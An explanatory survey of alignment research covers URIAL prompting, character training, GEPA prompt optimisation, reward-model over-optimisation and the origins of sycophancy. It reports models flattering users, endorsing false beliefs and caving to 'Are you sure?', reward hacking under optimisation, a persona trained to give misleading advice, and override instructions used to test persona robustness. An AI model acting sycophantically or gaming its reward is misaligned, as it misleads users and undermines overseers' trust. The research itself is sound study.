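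A comparison of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version on 1,000 questions found that, on average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and about 8% were shifted. Two other pairs, whose tuned models had received only SFT, gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot", which open a reply, organise it or introduce a warning or refusal. Words carrying the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted, and differences were largest near the start of the reply.

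Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models with a prompt they called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in total. GPT-4 rated responses to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average scores.

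| Base model | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With a bare question-and-answer template, the smaller Llama scored 2.90 and the larger 3.33, so most of the improvement was available without training. The exact examples mattered little, since a different set of three gave Mistral 4.64 instead of 4.63.

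These scores are GPT-4's judgments, and style may have influenced them. The smaller Llama scored 3.56 for factuality with plain examples, which lacked URIAL's instructions and polished style, and 4.16 with URIAL. Either URIAL brought out more accurate answers or GPT-4 gave polished answers more credit for accuracy, and the ratings don't show which. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-based judgments in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, but style might have influenced them too.

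URIAL also draws indirectly on preference training. Lin and colleagues wrote its examples to resemble the structured, polite answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a style they thought a reward model had probably instilled. URIAL shows that a base model can adopt this style from a prompt once someone has found it. Lin and colleagues don't recommend prompting as a general replacement for training, which they think may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act over many steps.

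### Why a few tokens can matter

In a reply of 200 tokens, 8% is 16 tokens, and a single one can be enough to change what the reply accomplishes. Suppose a tuned model reviewing the coffee plan writes "The most serious problem is the", followed by "forecast". The base model might rank "name", "slogan" and "logo" above "forecast". After "forecast", though, the base model may well predict every later token, including the explanation that the plan ignores cancellations. The method would find one shifted position in 200, even though the base model by itself would have criticised the company's name instead of the forecast.

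This happens because the base model always sees the tuned model's text up to that point. The measurement therefore shows how often the base model would continue in the same direction, but it is little evidence of whether the base model would have started in that direction. Greetings and warnings may change many more tokens without changing the substance.

Ranks can also hide a large change in probability. If "forecast" is the base model's top choice with a probability of 25%, and training raises this to 99%, the position counts as unshifted. A user who samples replies in the normal way would see the flaw identified about four times as often. (Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, so this difference would not have affected their scores.)

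Even tokens that look stylistic can affect the content of an answer. In one example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), an aligned model begins its answer with "To find" where the base model would have begun with a heading. This opening restates the goal of the question and leads into a step-by-step solution, a structure that helps the aligned model reach correct answers more consistently. The paper still classes this as superficial knowledge, so it does not use "superficial" to mean unimportant. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and aligned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

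Examining the network's internals leads to a different conclusion from counting its output tokens. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text it has read, but not for the model as a whole. Post-training involved weights in the early layers and changed how the model draws on the text when it processes the question, which affected how well it judged. In some models, less information was available at the point of answering after post-training, so a deep change is not necessarily an improvement.

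*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the vague word "superficial" with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance using the model. This measure covers several ways of adapting a model, including training on small datasets, making small changes to the weights and controlling the model as it runs. On mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, pre-trained models could already reach strong performance, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, the ability comes from pretraining, and post-training lets people use it by writing a sentence or two. That is a large practical difference for a user who would never find the longer program, even if the change is superficial in the hypothesis's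 sense.

### System prompts against character training

Training may also make a behaviour harder to dislodge. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model with these statements in its system prompt answered a set of requests, and the small model answered the same requests without them. They then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. This closely resembles context distillation, except that the model also learns what to avoid. Finally, they trained the small model on 12,000 texts it had written, in which it described its character or talked to another copy of itself.

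One study tested how firmly each persona held by adding instructions, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its "real identity". A separate classifier then predicted the intended persona from each response. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Character training held up best on average, ahead of activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the network's internal signals. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the full method and between 0.66 and 0.84 for DPO alone.

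A language model also judged the trained models' responses more coherent than the prompted ones. The trained models won 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, with a standard error of six points. Maiya and colleagues observed that Gemma exaggerated less than the others when prompted, so the advantage of training partly depends on how well a model performs when prompted.

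Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned "the spirit of the constitution as opposed to just the letter of it", because training also suppressed traits opposed to the desired ones, even though the statements had not mentioned those opposed traits. This is generalisation beyond the wording, but only in how the models expressed character. The classifier and the judge assessed whether a response sounded loving or sarcastic, and nobody checked whether the loving assistant gave better advice. The judge was the model that had written the preferred answers for training, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity.

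The malicious persona provides some evidence about the content of the models' answers, not just their tone, because its statements included giving plausible but misleading advice. After training, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67% to 54%, while Qwen's stayed at about 74%. Llama had apparently learned to give wrong answers as well as to sound malicious, but Qwen showed no such change on this test.

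A persona this firm would suit the bank that wants to encourage its customers, but it would make the model less steerable for the coffee entrepreneur.

### Optimised prompts against reinforcement learning

People wrote the prompts discussed so far, spending hours on them at most. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for better prompts. Its program runs a prompt on a few tasks and collects the model's attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages. A language model uses this material to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. The next round starts from a candidate with the best score so far on at least one example.

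"GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning" compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from numerical scores alone. Both started from the same model, Qwen3 8B, and the same simple prompts. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
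| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The scores come from task metrics, so this comparison measures the objective more directly than any reader's rating would. However, it does not test RLHF, because the reward did not include human preferences. If the scores came from a reward model that rated encouraging responses higher, GEPA would presumably find prompts that produce them.

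One of the optimised prompts shows how the gains came about, because it states the purpose of a search that the original wording left unexplained. The starting instruction for the second search in HotpotQA told the model only to produce a query from a question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version explains that the query should find the documents that are still missing, and warns against paraphrasing the original question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the prompt tells the model to search for the region.

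Such a prompt works only if the model can act on it. Agrawal and colleagues attribute part of their success to recent models being better at following instructions, so better training seems to have made careful prompting more useful, at least on these tasks. The prompts also transferred between models. Those developed on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But a variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered Qwen3's score on IFBench from 36.9 to 28.2.

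Changes of wording that a person would ignore can sharply lower a trained model's score. Agrawal and colleagues ran their search in reverse, looking for a prompt that kept all the necessary instructions but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompt they found mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on 30 problems, with five attempts at each, fell from 76% to 10%. The instructions showed the required format with a placeholder where the answer should go, and in most responses the model copied the placeholder. It followed the wording of the format rule exactly but left out the answer, so the score does not show how many problems it solved.

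## Over-optimisation measured against a known true reward

To find out when training has gone too far, researchers need to know the true reward of a model's responses at many points during training. If the true reward is what people want, researchers have to ask people at every point, which is slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a model in place of people.

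### A gold model instead of raters

The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, as the source of the true reward and called it the gold model. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons without any human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters each. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, using best-of-N sampling or PPO, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score throughout.

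They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, the standard formula is KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing the best of 10 responses gives a divergence of about 1.4 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. Since scores tend to rise with the square root of the divergence, they used d = √KL as the distance.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

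best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The numbers a and b are fitted to the results. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β is unrelated to optimisation pressure.) A larger a makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger b makes the fall earlier and steeper. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. The second formula cannot be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

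The following table is an illustration for best-of-N sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Responses sampled (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), or 2.5, and falls to zero at twice that distance. Ten samples achieve almost three-quarters of the peak gain. Past the peak, the gain falls slowly as N increases, and the last row is far outside the range the experiments covered. With these numbers, someone who stopped at 60,000 samples would have lost only 7% of the peak gain, although the proxy score would still have been rising.

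Under the second formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, because training can change a model in ways that affect neither score. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

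Larger proxies gave better results. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, and b shrank smoothly as size increased. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved results, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not.

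In these experiments, a language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The larger model therefore does not seem to have exploited the proxy's flaws sooner. The experiments covered only those two sizes, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

### Why the true score falls

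Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for luck, so the gold score keeps rising, by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the proxy may have learned that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in that data. The team had seen such answers in other experiments. On this reading, a larger proxy has a smaller b because it scores unfamiliar text more accurately.

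### What the gold score leaves out

The researchers know the true reward in these experiments only because they chose it. The gold model had itself learned from InstructGPT's raters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT's training had rewarded hedging. If so, an evasive answer about a cannonball and a pumpkin could earn a high "true" reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures errors between the proxy and the gold model, but not between the gold model's labels and what people actually want. Rater bias is part of that unmeasured error. They also warn that reward models may have correlated errors. A critique of the coffee plan that sounds frank but misses the forecast might therefore score well with both the proxy and the gold model, and would then count as an improvement.

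The experiments also don't vary the instruction while holding the task fixed. They average the gold score over a broad mix of prompts, so a fall in the average could mean either that the model has stopped following instructions or that it is following them with worse content. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to request both a blunt and an encouraging critique of the same plan and check each response against its request.

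### Signs of the same problem without a gold model

Bai and colleagues saw an earlier sign of over-optimisation in 2022, in their test with two reward models fitted to separate halves of the data. The two scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, according to Lambert, gains on the reward model used in training stopped carrying over to the other. The language model had apparently learned to score well on one particular reward model. Larger reward models were more robust in this test too.

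DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and tested each with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the starting model, their win rate rose and then fell. When the constraint was weak, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

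The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The decline remained after correcting for the length of the summaries, so length did not fully explain it.

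Their explanation is that comparisons leave too much undecided. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, where one rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with either. The DPO loss then depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two. A model that gives them 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that puts almost all its probability on the third. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move probability to text that no one has judged.

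This study is harder to interpret than the gold-model experiments because GPT-4 did not label the training data, so some of the decline could reflect a difference between GPT-4's standards and the human labellers'. Still, the early rise suggests that GPT-4 and the labellers agreed on much of what makes a good summary. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as consistent across training methods and model sizes, although the results for IPO show that its severity can vary greatly.

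### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats of divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The argument treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons tell us about at most 2M of them. The best of m draws is typically about σ√(2 ln m) above average, so even perfect use of the data cannot be expected to do better than that. Divergence sets the other limit, since K nats can buy a gain of at most σ√(2K), the same amount that the formula for the optimum gives when rewards follow a bell curve. Together these give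 an upper bound of

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound.

The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats. If the gain were proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

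The theory describes a limit on the true reward but does not predict that the true reward will fall with further optimisation. In its construction, the proxy's score is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so raising the expected score cannot lower the expected true reward. An ordinary reward model, however, can be badly overconfident about unfamiliar responses, so optimising for its score can lower the true reward.

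To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gold score that best-of-N sampling could reach on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but much weaker evidence for the square root. For the two larger proxies, √ln M did fit better than ln M when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the √ln M fit dropped to around 95%, and ln M fitted slightly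 better for the smallest proxy.

The experiments used no human labels and trained no language model. They used best-of-N sampling and a second method that reweighted sampled responses by exp(β × proxy score) to imitate the theoretical optimum of RLHF. The result therefore concerns what optimisation against a reward model could achieve, and PPO may achieve less.

### When a better judge trains a worse writer

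Reward models increasingly give their verdicts as text instead of a number. These generative reward models, or judges, can also reason about two responses before choosing one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether judges that reason are also better for training other models. Their gold model, with 32 billion parameters, learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They used it to label story pairs for training smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of these judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict, and the rest were trained with GRPO to reason first.

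At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on pairs of human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train language models by online DPO, which keeps drawing new pairs of responses from the model being trained. In seven of eight matched settings, the model trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, which converts results of pairwise comparisons into ratings. Models trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for models trained with verdict-only judges.

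One reasoning judge appeared to get worse at training a language model while its own accuracy was still improving. It agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300, but the language model trained with the 300-step judge was worse. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories is evidently a poor guide to how well it will score stories from a model trained to get high scores from it. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of the implicit reward in DPO had little connection with the quality of the trained model.

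The advantage of verdict-only judges is less certain. The gold model was also verdict-only and came from the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it may share their preferences. A different judge, also from that family, preferred stories from the verdict-only runs in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the verdict-only run's peak began with the same line. The gold model still rated them highly, but a reader who asked for several stories probably would not.

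Raychev and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the convention of the earlier formula, their β ranged from 10 to 500, and the highest value gave the highest gold rating. Ratings generally rose with optimisation pressure, apart from a slight dip between β values of 50 and 100, so a weak penalty alone does not show that a model has been over-optimised.

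### Using several reward models

If one reward model overrates a strange response, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

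For example, suppose four proxies give a gimmicky critique a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 10, while all five give a sound critique 2. The gimmicky critique wins by 2.8 to 2 if we average the scores, but loses by 1 to 2 if we take the lowest. It also loses if we subtract half the variance from the average, which lowers its score to −3.7 and leaves the sound critique at 2.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the lowest-score and variance methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest-score and variance methods reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large,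 which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. These five learned from identical labels, so if the labels are biased towards encouragement, all five will probably share that bias. Neither the lowest score nor the variance will then reveal the problem.

### Limiting divergence

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the gold score's peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more than this in their experiments. It made the gold score settle earlier but did not change the score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A developer without a gold model has to use human comparisons or a second reward model to estimate where the peak is.

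A limit on divergence offers less protection if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and gaining no true reward.

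For example, if the chance that a response has an error above x is 1/x², errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A model that produces them once in a hundred gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original model. Producing errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. Almost all the model's responses are unchanged, so its true reward hardly changes.

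The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. If errors are light-tailed, as on a bell curve, and independent of true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit, provided that true reward has no upper bound. They examined the scores of two open reward models and found them broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated, and found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of under 0.03 points.

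This is reassuring about rare, enormous errors, at least in those two models. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice, and the falling gold scores in the earlier experiments support that doubt. A proxy that overrates long answers, for instance, can do steady damage without any extreme error. Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic damage from extreme errors, but not this steady damage.

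### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the trained model's own responses, fit a new reward model and train again. This addresses the likely cause of the fall, because the new reward model learns from the unfamiliar text that the old one scored wrongly. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same and distances add up. In an earlier test that held the amount of data fixed, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred a model whose training comparisons included responses from later, better models.

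Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter language model. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round, and keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the newest. For most methods, though, the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

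Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with an improved reward model. Restarting each round from the SFT model was more reliable, but it limited how far later rounds could optimise the model.

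## Mis-specified rewards and how experiments tell them from over-optimisation

The gold-model experiments mostly kept one reward and optimised against it increasingly hard. If the true reward rises and then falls in such a run, the reward being optimised was a good enough guide at first and training went too far. An experiment on mis-specification instead changes the reward, or the raters behind it, and keeps the starting model, the method and the optimisation pressure the same. If one reward produces the intended behaviour and the other doesn't, the difference comes from the reward.

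Suppose an assistant tells the coffee entrepreneur that her plan looks solid, although it leaves out cancellations. Its developers then retrain it with a tenth of the optimisation pressure. If it now points out the omission, they had over-optimised. If it is still more flattering than the model they started from, less pressure only slows the damage. They would then have to keep the original pressure and try new preference comparisons, perhaps from raters who check forecasts.

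Separating mis-specification from over-optimisation requires a narrow definition of mis-specification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts a reward as mis-specified whenever it fails to rank responses as the true objective would. Every learned reward model misranks some responses, so by that definition over-optimisation never occurs without mis-specification. The narrower definition covers only rewards that already tend to favour the worse responses among those the starting model ordinarily produces.

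### Why agreement can rise with training

Shapira and colleagues work this out for sycophancy. Let g(x, y) be 1 if a response endorses the false belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. If training reaches the optimum, the probability of endorsement changes by

Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(β · r) over the starting model's responses to the prompt, and the covariance is over the same responses. It is positive if agreeing responses tend to have larger values of exp(β · r) than the others. Because g has only two values, the change also equals

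p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x),

where p is the starting model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average among the rest.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses agree with a false belief, and agreement earns exactly one extra point. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.52. The rate of agreement rises by 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, to 54%.

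| β | Agreement scores one point higher | No reward gap | Correction scores one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 14% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 2% |

Optimisation pressure increases down each column, and the reward changes across each row. In the first column, agreement rises from the start, so no stopping point would have avoided the increase.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never agrees with the belief, so Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from this effect. That inference holds only under weak optimisation pressure. If the model starts out agreeing 1% of the time and agreement earns one extra point of reward, it agrees less than 3% of the time at β = 1, but 17% at β = 3 and 60% at β = 5.

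For small β, the change is approximately β · p(1 − p) times the difference between the average rewards of the two groups. For large β, the highest scores matter more than the averages because the reward is in an exponent. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 5. Corrections average 1 and agreeing replies average 0.5, so training with a small β lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. The rate returns to 30% near β = 0.3 and reaches 71% at β = 1. This is over-optimisation, and it comes from the same formula as the mis-specified reward in the table. An experiment at a single value of β could not tell the two apart.

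Best-of-N sampling works similarly, except that only the ranking of the rewards matters. The change in agreement is N times the covariance between g and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given response. This formula is exact for best-of-N as developers run it, whereas PPO only approximates the optimum.

### From biased raters to a biased reward

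Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to mixed comparisons, in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. They average, over these pairs, the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing response. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when its average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the absurd replies lose so heavily. The reward therefore leans slightly towards correction.

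Real raters do not follow the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap stays positive if the average log-odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error of the fitted choice probabilities and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For example, if the average error is two percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, there must be a gap if raters favour agreement by about 56 to 44 in every mixed pair.

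The bias depends on what the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a question doesn't remove it. If one founder is sure that no subscriber will ever cancel and another is sure that everyone will cancel within a month, a reward model trained on ratings from people like them could favour agreeing with both.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as crowdworkers did in their chats for Bai and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using raters who didn't write the prompts would produce less sycophantic rewards.

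### What human comparisons reward

The evidence that raters favour agreement comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They began by testing two versions of Claude, two of GPT, and Llama 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. That would matter to the coffee entrepreneur, who wrote her own plan. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

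To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from these labels. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

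If the six points meant that raters chose agreement 56% of the time, all else equal, the reward gap would be 0.24. Under the formula, agreement would rise from 30% to only 35% at β = 1, but to 83% at β = 10. A slight preference in the comparisons can therefore dominate the trained model's behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote a test set of 266 misconceptions. For each, crowdworkers chose between a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They mostly chose the explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and could not always tell which argument was right. Flattery does not explain their errors, because they were not the users who supposedly held the beliefs.

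The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar problem. It usually scored the truthful explanation higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Against a correction without an explanation, the sycophantic response scored higher 95% of the time. This second comparison is weaker evidence of sycophancy because the sycophantic responses were also far more elaborate. The team had chosen each sycophantic response from 4,096 candidates for its score on another reward model.

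### The same pressure with different rewards

Sharma and colleagues also held the optimisation pressure fixed and changed the reward. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception, and had each of three judges pick the best. The first was the Claude 2 reward model. The second was the same model with a short exchange added before the conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The third was an ideal judge that always picked a truthful response if there was one.

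For the hardest misconceptions, the winning response was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% with the ideal judge. Since the ideal judge always picks a truthful response when there is one, its 25% must be misconceptions for which none of the 4,096 attempts was truthful. The reward model accounts for the other 50 percentage points. Adding the request for truthfulness made the winning responses more truthful, but still much less truthful than those the ideal judge picked.

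Increasing optimisation pressure had mixed effects. In a separate test with up to 32 ordinary samples, stronger selection with the Claude 2 reward model made a different model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's wrong attribution of a poem. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, misattribution and biased feedback both increased. This is consistent with the covariance account, in which the effect depends on the responses of the model being optimised as well as on the reward. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed to it.

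Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps directly, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. For each prompt, such as one suggesting that muscle turns into fat without exercise, they generated 64 responses with a system prompt requiring agreement and 64 with one requiring accuracy. They scored all 128 with open reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar across reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they suggested an answer.

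They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but this compares only one pair of models.

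The 30–40% figure is less secure than the result about direction. The two system prompts may have changed the tone and length of the responses as well as their position, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured an encouraging style. Also, not every prompt contains a mistake. In one example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

A later study suggests that biased comparisons are not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint, including those from the supervised stage, which comes before any preference training.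 Biased comparisons cannot have caused it at that stage, but the example conversations might have.

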